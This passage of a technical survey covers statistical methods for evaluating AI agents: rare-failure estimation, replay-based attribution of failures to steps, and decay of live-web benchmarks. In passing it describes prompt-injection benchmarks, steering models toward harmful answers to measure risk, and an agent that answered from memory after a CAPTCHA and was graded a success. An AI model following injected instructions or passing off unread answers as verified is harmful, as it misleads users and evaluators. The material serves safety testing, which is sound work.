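An evaluator rarely knows these probabilities in advance, so many versions of the method set the stages during the test. They score each run by how close it is to failing, keep the highest-scoring runs, and use the lowest score among them as the next threshold. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that an estimate made this way is unbiased if every new sample comes exactly from the distribution of runs above the threshold. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates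 how often people get a model to ignore its safety training, notes that adaptive thresholds have a drawback because each one depends on the same samples used to estimate the probability of passing it. The running estimate therefore depends on the path the test happened to take.

#### What the 21 per cent assumes

López and Azarbahram's estimate is unbiased if the samples at each stage are independent draws from the right distribution, and their variance formula leaves out the dependence between stages. In practice, the 1,000 continuations at the second stage start from only about 100 snapshots, roughly ten from each, so the design effect applies here too. If the correlation between continuations from one snapshot is 0.2, the relative error is 34 per cent instead of 21, according to a rough calculation that treats each stage separately. An evaluator can measure the error directly by repeating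 the procedure from the start several times and comparing the estimates.

The environment has to meet two conditions, which López and Azarbahram call restartability and independent continuation. Restartability requires a complete snapshot, and independent continuation requires new random numbers for each copy, so the evaluator has to change the random number generator's position after checking the restore. Otherwise the shop's simulated payment service would time out at the same moment in all ten copies, and the evaluator would count one chance event ten times.

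Splitting also needs a failure that develops gradually. If an agent issues a refund without any earlier sign, the evaluator can't tell which unfinished runs are closer to failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) discusses this difficulty for events such as an agent deleting important data. The ideal score for an unfinished run would be the probability that it eventually fails. But before the first step that probability is the failure rate, so an evaluator who could calculate the score would already know the rate.

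### Weighted Ensemble

Weighted Ensemble, a relative of splitting, drops the requirement that every failure pass through the same stages. Researchers first used it to simulate how proteins bind to one another. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues applied it to language models, with partly written responses in place of partly completed simulations:

1. Start N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
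2. Let the model extend each response by a fixed number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the responses into groups that seem similarly likely to end in the failure.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's members in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete. The estimate is the total weight of those that failed.

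For example, suppose 98 of 100 partial responses look harmless and two look suspicious, so the groups have total weights of 0.98 and 0.02. After the evaluator gives each group 50 places, each harmless response has a weight of 0.0196 and each suspicious one 0.0004. If five suspicious responses end in failure and no harmless ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 per cent.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any number of responses and any grouping. A bad grouping makes the estimate noisier but does not shift its average. The harmless-looking group also keeps some places, so failures that come from it still count.

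#### How much it helped

The main experiment used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. Liu and colleagues wanted to know how often it continued a given opening with a story that a classifier rated as toxic. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and they repeated it with 40 random seeds. The last column shows how many direct samples it would take to match the accuracy of one Weighted Ensemble sample:

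| How the method grouped partial stories | Estimates equal to zero | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Model's internal activity (layer 4), later the toxicity score | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Internal activity (layer 3 and final layer), later the score | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Internal activity (layer 3), later the score | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| At random | 91.2% | 0.18 |

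The toxicity score was a poor guide early on because the first words of a story rarely reveal how it will end. The best grouping halved the number of samples needed, compared with a reduction by a factor of several hundred in the splitting example. Estimates from that grouping had a standard deviation of 2.00 in 100,000, and the rate was about 1.24 in 100,000, so a single estimate could easily be wrong by more than the rate itself. The table also shows selected groupings from a larger set, and an evaluator has to choose one before knowing which will work.

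Liu and colleagues also report how far each method's average estimate was from a reference rate, and their best groupings came within 1 to 4 per cent. The reference rate is too imprecise for such a fine comparison. It is 1.24 in 100,000, estimated from 1,048,576 direct samples, so only 13 samples were toxic and the relative error is about 28 per cent.

They then tested larger models on harmful requests. With 1,024 samples, the method estimated Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers about disinformation at 2.2 per cent, compared with a reference rate of 2.6 per cent. For illegal goods, the estimate was 0.31 per cent and the reference rate was 0.25 per cent. Direct sampling can find failures this common, so these results provide little evidence about how well the method estimates much rarer ones.

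#### Extending it to agents

Liu and colleagues copy only text. To copy an agent's run, the evaluator also needs a snapshot of its environment. Wang and colleagues, for example, save both the conversation and the filesystem when they fork their coding agents.

The evaluator has to take the snapshots between complete turns and give each copy its own isolated environment and, as in splitting, new random numbers. If a snapshot leaves something out, a restored copy may fail more or less often than the original would have, and the proof that the estimate is unbiased no longer applies. Weighted Ensemble can be used even though the agent depends on its whole history, because the earlier work on the method that Liu and colleagues cite does not assume a memoryless system.

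Snapshot speed matters much more here than when an evaluator forks once. Reallocating 1,000 runs at 20 points could take up to 20,000 pairs of saves and restores. At about 1.5 seconds per pair, the speed measured for the E2B microVM system, 20,000 pairs would add more than eight hours of machine time. The most effective groupings also used the model's internal activity, which an evaluator cannot see in a hosted model. The evaluator would instead have to group runs by a score or by transcript features, and the method could then do worse than direct sampling, as it did with the toxicity score.

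### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator runs a different agent that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. If the tested agent has policy π and the substitute has policy π′, the estimate from N runs of the substitute is

estimate = (1/N) Σ w(run) × F(run)

where F is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise, and the weight w is the probability of the run under π divided by its probability under π′. If the substitute takes a failing path 100 times as often as the tested agent would, each such run counts for one hundredth.

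Both agents face the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel:

w(run) = [π(a₁ | h₁)/π′(a₁ | h₁)] × [π(a₂ | h₂)/π′(a₂ | h₂)] × …

An evaluator therefore does not need to know how often the payment service times out, as long as it times out equally often for both models. This is an advantage over calculating exact bounds from an incomplete search. The evaluator does need both models' probabilities for everything the agent wrote. The method also requires a reset but no forks. The same weights can adjust runs an organisation has already logged, though this adds complications.

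Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single sample can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0 per cent of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

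To estimate the rate for each request with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its internal activity a vector that pushes it towards harmful answers. Using importance sampling, they matched the estimates from direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

#### When the substitute misses some failures

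The estimate is unbiased if the substitute has some chance of producing every failure that the tested agent can produce, but in practice a very small chance is not enough. Suppose the refund agent wrongly decides to make an exception in 6 runs out of 10,000 and misreads the order in another 4, so it breaks the rule in 0.1 per cent of runs. The substitute wrongly decides to make an exception in half of its runs but misreads the order in only one run in a million.

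In 1,000 runs, the substitute will produce about 500 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.0012. The estimate will be very close to 0.06 per cent in nearly every repetition of the test, which is 40 per cent too low. About once in 1,000 repetitions, the substitute will misread an order. That one run will have a weight of 400 and raise the estimate to about 40 per cent. The average over all repetitions is correct, but nobody runs the test thousands of times.

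Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. They warn that evaluators cannot detect it from the observed weights, because the missing failures are the ones with the largest weights. In the example, all the observed weights are identical, which makes the estimate look excellent.

Angell and colleagues mix the tested model's probabilities into the substitute's at every token, so that any failure possible under the tested model is also possible under the substitute. Weights can still be enormous in long runs. An equal mixture gives each token at least half its original probability, so a 100-token run could still be up to 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than under the tested model. An evaluator can instead choose the model once per run, use the tested agent for half of the runs, and calculate the weights for this mixture as a whole, so that no weight exceeds 2. The estimate will still usually miss the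 misread orders, because 500 runs of the tested agent would include only 0.2 of them on average, but one that does appear will not distort the result.

Changing the definition of failure can create the same problem. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a story opening led to toxic text above a strict threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The true rate rose from about 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Two methods with substitutes adapted to the strict threshold gave estimates of 11.3 and 12.1 for the lower one, about 60 per cent too low. Weighted Ensemble, which always samples from the tested model, gave estimates between 28.5 and 29.5 with its three groupings based on internal activity. This makes it attractive when the definition of failure may change after the test, for example if the shop later decides that store credit also counts as a refund.

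#### How far the newest results reach

Yang and colleagues estimated the smallest probabilities. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts the model's weights to make an event more likely and penalizes the model for concentrating on a few easy ways to produce it. They tested it on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. It needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of direct sampling, including the time to train the adjusted model, for certain words that appear in GPT-2 Small's output with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. A competing method that repeatedly alters parts of a sampled text recorded no hits for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

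The gains were much smaller for events made of several parts. The best saving was a factor of 35 when three particular words had to appear in a fixed order, and 11 when they could appear in any order. For more common events, training used more computing than it saved. Estimating the probability of one three-word event, which was 0.26 per cent, took about 60 times as much computing as direct sampling. The largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters, and no output was longer than 50 tokens. An agent's failure may depend on several decisions spread over thousands of tokens, so the multi-word results are the better guide for agent evaluations.

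Searching for inputs instead of outputs can also produce misleading estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study how often random inputs make a given word the model's top choice. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest words, so it estimated their probability as zero. Their alternative applies splitting to the model's internal activity. It avoids many of these zeros but depends on how well a fitted distribution describes that activity.

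Yang and colleagues checked their results with a better method for measuring simple events, such as whether a chosen word appears. In each ordinary run, they added up the model's probability of writing the word at every step until it first appeared. The average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of the share of runs in which the word appears, and every run contributes to it, even if the word never appears. For the rarest events in the 50-token tests, the relative error was 0.74 per cent. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities could do the same for a failure that consists of one recognisable action. For a refund call that the agent can phrase in many ways, the evaluator would first have to add up the probabilities of all the phrasings.

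### What a second continuation reveals

Restoring a state and continuing from it twice gives an estimate of θ², where θ is the agent's chance of failing from that state. No number of single runs can provide this estimate. Let X₁ and X₂ be the results of two independent continuations, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Both results are 1 with probability θ², so the average of X₁X₂ is θ². Squaring a single result doesn't work because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so the average of X₁² is just θ.

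Suppose the refund agent fails in 10 per cent of runs. Every plan might carry a 10 per cent risk, or one plan in ten might lead to certain failure while the others are safe. Single runs look the same in both cases. If the agent is run twice from each plan, both runs fail 1 per cent of the time in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. The shop could prevent all the failures in the second case by checking the plan, but this would not help in the first.

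The same pairs give the correlation in the design effect:

ρ = (share of pairs in which both fail − p²)/(p(1 − p))

This gives 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With m continuations from a state, x of which fail, the unbiased estimate of θ² is x(x − 1)/(m(m − 1)). If 3 of 30 fail, the estimate is 0.0069. Squaring the observed 10 per cent gives 0.01. That method overestimates θ² on average because it counts chance variation between continuations as part of the risk.

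### Resets in the theory of learning

Reinforcement learning theorists call this difficulty the double-sampling problem. An agent may guess that the total reward following an action will be v. It can test the guess against Y, the reward it receives plus its estimate of the total reward from the next state. A correct guess equals the average of Y, so the agent needs to estimate (v − average of Y)². Squaring the difference between v and one observed Y adds the variance of Y on average, so a correct guess looks wrong whenever the environment is random. With two independent observations from the same state and action, the product (v − Y₁)(v − Y₂) averages to (v − average of Y)².

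A learner that can return to a visited state can collect those observations. Mhammedi and colleagues' algorithm SimGolf does this by drawing many next states from the same state and action and averaging them. They prove that the number of samples it needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows only polynomially with the number of steps and the required accuracy. The proof assumes that the candidates include a correct value function and that there is a limit on how widely different policies can spread over the states. Earlier algorithms for the same setting needed stronger assumptions about the candidates. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a learner without such resets cannot match this result.

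Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't use value functions, and they get a positive result only by combining two kinds of reset. The first returns the learner to states it has visited, and the second starts it from a well-spread selection of states. Their proof covers only Block MDPs, in which a small number of hidden states produces everything the learner observes. In *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, Li (2026) shows that with the second kind of reset alone, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Under a stronger condition on the selection of states, it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

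These theorems concern learning a good policy, which requires comparing an enormous number of possible policies. An evaluator only has to test one. About 9,600 independent runs are enough to estimate any failure rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the length of each run or the number of states in the environment.

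## Finding which step caused a failure

The shop can't learn what to fix from a failure rate alone. The forbidden refund could come from the lookup, the plan or the refund call. Developers often ask a person or a language model to read the transcript and identify the step that caused the failure. An evaluator who can fork the run can test that answer.

### Why reading the transcript is not enough

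Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to Shah, the best language model identified the decisive step in about 14 per cent of cases. Newer models still do poorly when they only read the transcript. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found low step accuracy for every model it tested. On the longer runs, commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

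The labels may be part of the problem, since one failure can have several plausible causes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) checked some labels by letting agents continue from recorded prefixes, to see whether the chance of success fell at the labelled step. It did not fall at 9 of the 12 tested steps labelled by a model, or at 5 of the 10 labelled by a person. Judges based on GPT-6 also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in.

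*Who&When Pro*, a benchmark from 2026, uses failures with a known cause. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs that then fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs with 18 types of error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests on 1,750 runs by groups of agents and leaves out the single-agent runs because models already score close to the maximum on them. But an inserted error may stand out more than an agent's own mistakes, so a high score does not show that a model can find the cause of a natural failure.

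Patterns across many transcripts can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed a safety benchmark that hides harmful instructions in material the agent reads. The benchmark's designers put the instructions in a response from a simulated service in 84.6 per cent of the tasks. The share was almost the same among runs where the agent acted unsafely, at 84.9 per cent, so it does not show that agents trust services too much. After adjustment for the types of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for services as for local files. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show which is more dangerous.

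### Changing one step and running forward

To test a step, the evaluator works as follows:

1. Restore the state from just before the step.
2. Change the step, or let the agent choose its action again.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times from the same state.
4. Run a second set of continuations in which the agent's original action stays in place.
5. Compare the failure rates of the two sets, with a confidence interval for the difference.

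Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, offers five kinds of change. In the refund run, an evaluator could use them to:

- redraw an action, by letting the agent write a new plan after the same lookup;
- force an action, by replacing the plan with a refusal;
- replace a response, by returning an order record without the words "final sale";
- edit the history, by removing the complaint from the conversation;
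- switch the model, by letting a different one take over from that point.

Redrawing leaves the agent and its situation unchanged, so it shows how much the outcome depended on the action the agent happened to pick. The other changes test a specific explanation, such as that the complaint misled the agent.

One success after changing a step proves little, because it may be luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements for it turns the failure into a success. If an agent succeeds on 20 per cent of retries anyway, five useless replacements will produce at least one success 67 per cent of the time. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) describes a stricter system, DoVer, which requires two successes in three attempts. At the same 20 per cent success rate, a useless change would pass that test about 10 per cent of the time.

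### Separating a step from the steps after it

Rerunning an early step also reruns every later one. If the evaluator restores the state before the lookup, the agent looks up the order again and then writes a new plan. In many of these reruns, the agent will plan to refuse the refund, so the lookup will appear to have caused the failure even if the agent finds the same record every time.

Shah handles this by choosing the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome, meaning that the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. After that step, the agent can no longer avoid the failure by deciding again. The evaluator can also compare redrawing a step with keeping it, as in the procedure above. The later steps are redrawn in both sets of continuations, so the difference in outcomes comes from the step itself.

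Suppose the evaluator starts 100 continuations from each of four points in the refund run. In this invented example, each row keeps one more recorded step than the row above:

| Recorded steps kept | Continuations with a forbidden refund (95% interval) | Rise from the row above, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 (14 to 30) | |
| Lookup | 23 (16 to 32) | 2 (−9 to 13) |
| Lookup and plan | 94 (88 to 97) | 71 (60 to 79) |
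| Lookup, plan and refund call | 100 (96 to 100) | 6 (1 to 12) |

The agent's plan seems to have led to the failure. Only 21 per cent of the continuations from before the lookup failed, and the rate is almost the same when the agent keeps its original lookup. It rises sharply only when the agent keeps its original plan. Comparing the original failed run only with the continuations from before the lookup could therefore wrongly attribute the 79-point difference to the lookup. The shop could have a program check each plan before the agent gains access to the refund tool.

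Shah's rule would select the refund call instead, because the call comes later than the plan and the interval for its effect excludes zero. The effect is small: with the plan in place, six of the 100 continuations still avoid the refund. With only ten continuations from each point, the interval would almost certainly include zero and the rule would select the plan. Evaluators should report the size of every effect and decide in advance how small an effect they will ignore. They also need stricter intervals for long runs, because in a run with 66 steps that have no effect, about three of the 95 per cent intervals would exclude zero by chance.

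#### Sharing the randomness

The two sets of continuations may also differ by luck. If the simulated payment service times out more often in one set, that set will contain fewer refunds whatever the agent planned. To reduce this noise, the evaluator can pair the continuations and give both members of a pair the same random numbers for their tools, with new numbers for each pair. If X and Y are the results of a pair,

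Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The estimate becomes more precise when the shared events affect both results in the same direction. If all the random numbers come from a single stream, one extra tool call shifts every later number, so each number should depend on the tool and how many times the agent has called it.

The model's randomness is harder to share between the two continuations. Shah does not do this because the continuations soon give the model different text to work from. Hosted models may not even give the same response to the same text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model again, and none of the four responses they could compare matched. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 responses. If the evaluator can't share the model's randomness, running more continuations will recover some of the lost precision.

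### When two steps fail together

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the refund tool rejects final-sale orders unless the agent has first marked the item as defective. To issue a forbidden refund, the agent must mark a sound item as defective and then request the refund. Suppose the agent makes each mistake 30 per cent of the time when it resamples that step.

Redrawing from the first step gives the agent two new chances to avoid the failure. It then fails in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of continuations, so the first step's effect is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Redrawing only the second step leaves a failure rate of 0.30, so that step's effect is 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although the failure rate can rise by only 0.91 in total, from 0.09 to 1.

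Shah divides the total with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. The evaluator holds some steps at their recorded actions, redraws the rest and measures the failure rate for each combination. A step's share is how much holding it raises the failure rate, averaged over every order in which the evaluator could hold the steps. Holding the first step raises the rate from 0.09 to 0.30 if the second is redrawn, and from 0.30 to 1 if the second is already held. These increases of 0.21 and 0.70 average 0.455, which is the first step's share. The second step receives the same share.

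Shah tested the method on an artificial run with these probabilities and a third step that had no influence. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The test used planted causes, and Shah's demonstrations used mocked tools, so the results show that the calculation works but not that it finds the causes of real agents' failures. The method also needs much more computation as runs get longer. Four steps have 16 combinations and 20 steps have more than a million, so Shah samples the orders at random.

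Shapley values can also assign blame to a step that only carries out an earlier decision. Suppose an agent always follows its plan, and a resampled plan leads to a refund, the failure in this case, 23 per cent of the time. Keeping either the original plan or the original refund call fixed makes the failure certain, so each receives half of the remaining 0.77. But fixing only the call forces a refund even when the resampled plan is to refuse one, which this agent would never do. The method works better for two separate mistakes than for a decision and its execution.

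### Repairs compared with retries

To test how well models diagnose failures, *ReplayRCA* compares a changed action with a retry. Its tasks come from a simulated retailer's back office. The researchers collected 62 failures by small models that had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. They also required that retries from the agent's first irreversible action succeed at most once in five attempts.

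Thirteen models read each transcript, chose one step and supplied one replacement action, but could not send the agent any advice. The score was the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate after the original action at the same step, averaged over the 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points (95 per cent interval 40 to 63). After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly, so the ranking means little. For five of the failures, no model found a repair, possibly because those failures needed more than one correction.

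When the researchers picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own action, the agent succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. Without these retries as a comparison, an evaluator would have counted such successes as repairs even though nothing had changed.

In one of the failed runs, the agent issued the right refunds for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models each rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations after each rewrite, compared with one of five after its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with two of five with the original amount.

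Five continuations per failure are enough to estimate an average over 62 failures, but often too few to support a claim about one run. In one run, two Claude models chose an earlier step, and the agent succeeded in three of five continuations from there, compared with none of five for the retry. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17, Fisher's exact test).

A successful repair also doesn't show where the failure began. As *ReplayRCA* explains, if an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, a correction at either step can save the run. The choice of step still matters. When *ReplayRCA* made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run, the model's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. On existing benchmarks, by contrast, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent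 Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), as cited in *ReplayRCA*.

The same model scored only 30.6 points when it watched the 62 runs step by step, without knowing which would fail, and could intervene once before an irreversible action. An evaluator who wants a model to stop bad refunds in progress should therefore test it on stopping them, not on explaining them afterwards.

### When a rerun only looks like a repair

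*Repair or Resample?* reports what happens when developers rerun a failed task from the start. Three systems of cooperating agents each attempted 200 web tasks once, which produced 536 usable failures. The researchers then compared complete reruns with their own tool, SymTrace, which replays recorded responses up to a chosen step and then lets the agents continue live.

The original failure recurred in 68.0 per cent of complete reruns and 80.8 per cent of SymTrace replays. SymTrace's advantage was 9.8 percentage points when the recorded part contained two or three steps, and 25.7 points when it contained at least nine. The replays still varied because everything after the chosen step ran live. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because it had received too many requests.

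Up to three complete reruns per failure turned 6.9 per cent of the failures into successes. Reruns in which the agents first reflected on their answer, or received criticism from another agent, did no better. Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three reruns.

A rerun can also produce the accepted answer while the original fault remains. In one task, agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They could not find the weather data in either the original run or the rerun, but in the rerun they guessed from general historical patterns and gave the accepted answer of 30 per cent.

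The researchers also tried a single targeted repair. After a program flagged a suspicious step, SymTrace replayed the run up to that point and gave the agents an instruction that addressed the problem. This fixed 20.1 per cent of the failures, compared with 3.7 per cent for an intervention at a random step, made without the program's evidence. But the researchers did not retry the suspicious step without the instruction, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step and how much from good advice or a lucky retry.

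### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's history for its behaviour should provide experimental evidence. The same agent should continue from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the respect that the explanation names. They describe four ways to change the history, which an evaluator could apply to the refund agent:

- **Correct an error.** If an earlier message misstates the refund rule, replace it with the correct rule.
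- **Change the source.** Show the customer's complaint, word for word, as a note from a colleague.
- **Insert a neutral substitute.** Replace the complaint with unrelated text of the same length, because deleting it would also shorten the conversation.
- **Add an error.** Put a false summary of the rule into a run that had none.

The apparent source of a statement can strongly affect whether a model corrects it. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them, unchanged, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared as their own reasoning.

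The edited history also has to match the environment's state. If the evaluator deletes an earlier refund from the conversation but leaves it in the database, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen naturally. To measure the full effect of that refund, the evaluator has to fork the run before the agent issued it.

The standard also requires measuring how well the restore worked, and the right measure depends on the claim. If the evaluator claims that one exact sequence of events would have changed, unedited continuations must match the original step by step under shared randomness. If the claim is about failure rates, the results of repeated continuations must match the original environment's within a margin set beforehand. Agreement among the copies is not enough to show that the restore worked. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots left out the random-number position, five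 copies with the same seed always agreed, even where they all differed from the original run.

Few studies come close to this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own two experiments do not apply the standard either. ReplayRCA meets part of the standard because it uses a deterministic environment and checks every earlier observation before changing a step.

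### From one failed run to others

The 71 points in the refund example apply to one plan, written after one conversation about one order. In another failed run, the agent may misread the order record, and checking the plan against that misreading would not help. To find out how often the plan is the main cause of failure, the evaluator must test a random sample of failed runs. If the plan has the largest effect in 30 of 40 such runs, the 95 per cent interval for its share of all failures is about 60 to 86 per cent.

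The choice of runs can change this answer. *ReplayRCA* includes only failures that recur reliably, and 41 of its 62 failures came from one small model. It also sought similar failures from a stronger model, but 210 attempts produced only three that recurred on fresh attempts, and a retry succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time for each of those. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about occasional failures, which make up most of a stronger agent's failures.

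The effect of a step also doesn't predict the effect of a fix. A check that blocks every plan containing an exception would have stopped this refund but might also stop permitted refunds, such as those for items that arrived broken. To measure both effects, the shop has to run the agent with and without the check on a representative set of orders, including many that caused no trouble.

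## Evaluating agents on live websites

An evaluator can restore the database of a shop they host, but can't reset a website that belongs to someone else. Many agents work on such websites, comparing prices, looking up statistics or searching for hotels. The evaluator can give each run a fresh browser, but this doesn't reset the rest of the state, which includes the site's prices, stock, page layout and records of earlier visits.

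A live website can change between runs, so ten runs of one task may start from ten different states, and their average score reflects the site's condition over the whole test period. Two agents never face exactly the same site, so a gap between their scores may come from changes in the site. The correct answer can change too, since last week's cheapest hotel room may be sold out today. Any order an agent places is real, and nobody can fully undo its effects. The evaluator also can't fork a run partway through to find out which step caused a failure.

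### How a site change can pass for a difference between agents

Suppose an evaluator has 300 tasks on live shopping sites. Agent A attempts them on 1 March and passes 180 (60 per cent). Agent B attempts them on 1 April and passes 150 (50 per cent). A standard test that treats the two results as independent gives p ≈ 0.01, so the evaluator concludes that A is better.

In fact, the two agents are identical. In mid-March, the sites behind 60 of the tasks added a pop-up that covers the search box, and the pass rate on those tasks fell from 60 to 10 per cent. This cost agent B 30 passes. If p_A and p_B are the agents' pass rates on a given date, the evaluator has measured

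p_B(April) − p_A(March) = [p_B(April) − p_A(April)] + [p_A(April) − p_A(March)]

The first bracket is the difference between the agents, which is zero here. The second is the effect of the site change, which is −10 points. To separate them, the evaluator would have to run A again in April. Using more tasks, even 3,000, would not separate them and would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

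Published gaps are often smaller than this. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The top nine scores range from 36.3 to 42.3 per cent, and most adjacent scores differ by less than a point. With 300 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way from chance. A site change that broke nine tasks could lower a score by up to a further three points, enough to drop an agent below several others.

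### How quickly live tasks go out of date

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on expiry. Pan and colleagues tested 780 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites released about a year earlier, and found that 96 of them (12 per cent) no longer worked on the live sites. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as evidence of how quickly such benchmarks decay. The figure probably understates the decay of the full collection, because Pan and colleagues had already excluded every task that mentioned a specific date or time, and those tasks are the most likely to expire. They kept 542 tasks for a new benchmark and had to repair 18 of them within three months.

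Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) later found a much higher figure. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, which introduced Online-Mind2Web, they report that 47 per cent of the 650 Mind2Web tasks they examined were invalid or had outdated reference paths. Yuan and colleagues describe this as nearly half the tasks becoming outdated within two years. However, the 47 per cent includes tasks where only the recorded sequence of clicks is out of date and an agent could still succeed another way. The two figures therefore can't be combined into a rate at which tasks become impossible.

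Reference answers also go out of date. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a contest based on WebRetriever, a benchmark that asks for one checkable answer from each live site. Han also tested the agent on 100 public tasks. In 13 of them, the reference answer differed from the site's, either because the site's data had changed or because the reference answer used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. Han does not count the two causes separately, so at most 13 answers were out of date. In either case, an agent that reads the site correctly is marked wrong.

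In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of changes to the web by keeping the agents' work fixed. They saved answers to 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a backpack for under $75, and had a language model check them against the live pages the agents had cited. The average score fell from 68.98 per cent to 63.01 per cent after 20 days and 61.42 per cent after 30. The judging model did not cause the drop, because its total varied by less than one point when it scored the same run five times.

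Huang and colleagues also did new runs of three agents, 30 days apart, and judged each run promptly. These scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents' ranking did not change. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings of the agents stayed the same. So the old answers had become outdated, but the tasks had not become noticeably harder. Evaluators can avoid most of this loss by grading each answer as soon as the run ends.

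Changes like these often produce no error message. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) re-executed 246 recorded runs, without using a model, on live servers that provide tools to agents. Of the 938 calls that completed, nearly all that differed from the recording succeeded but returned a different result. The published rates exclude another 320 calls that failed for undetermined reasons, so the true breakage rate may be higher.

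A website redesign can change agents' scores even if the tasks and answers stay the same. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) built six versions of each of three websites, in styles from different periods of the web, and kept the tasks and data the same. Agents that work from screenshots were more vulnerable to the changes than agents that read the page's text, though the text-based agents became brittle after training on a single version. A redesign between two tests can therefore harm one agent more than another, so an evaluator can't correct for it by measuring one agent's drop and adding that many points to every score.

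### Blocked access

Sixteen of the 100 sites were unreachable from the network Han used. The agent answered about 55 tasks correctly in at least one of its runs, which is 55 per cent of all the tasks, or about 65 per cent of those with reachable sites. If it had reached every site, the result would have been between 55 and 71 per cent.

Many sites also try to detect automated visitors, and may limit the number of requests or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, point out that sites such as Amazon do this only some of the time, so an agent may get through on one attempt and not on the next. They also note that the sports site ESPN may leave the National Hockey League off its home page in some countries, and that sites in the European Union may have to show a cookie banner. The same task can therefore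 be harder in one place than another, yet most of the evaluations they reviewed did not report where the agent ran.

An agent blocked by a website may still appear to succeed. An early version of Han's agent, for example, answered from memory after meeting a CAPTCHA. If such an answer is correct, a grader that checks only the answer will record a success even though the agent never read the page.

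Benchmark designers often remove sites that are hard for agents to access. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 139 popular sites and dropped those that blocked automated access or required a login, which left 108. Xue and colleagues also excluded sites with strong protection against bots. Removing these sites keeps failures caused by access rules from being counted as a lack of skill, but the scores then apply only to sites that admit agents.

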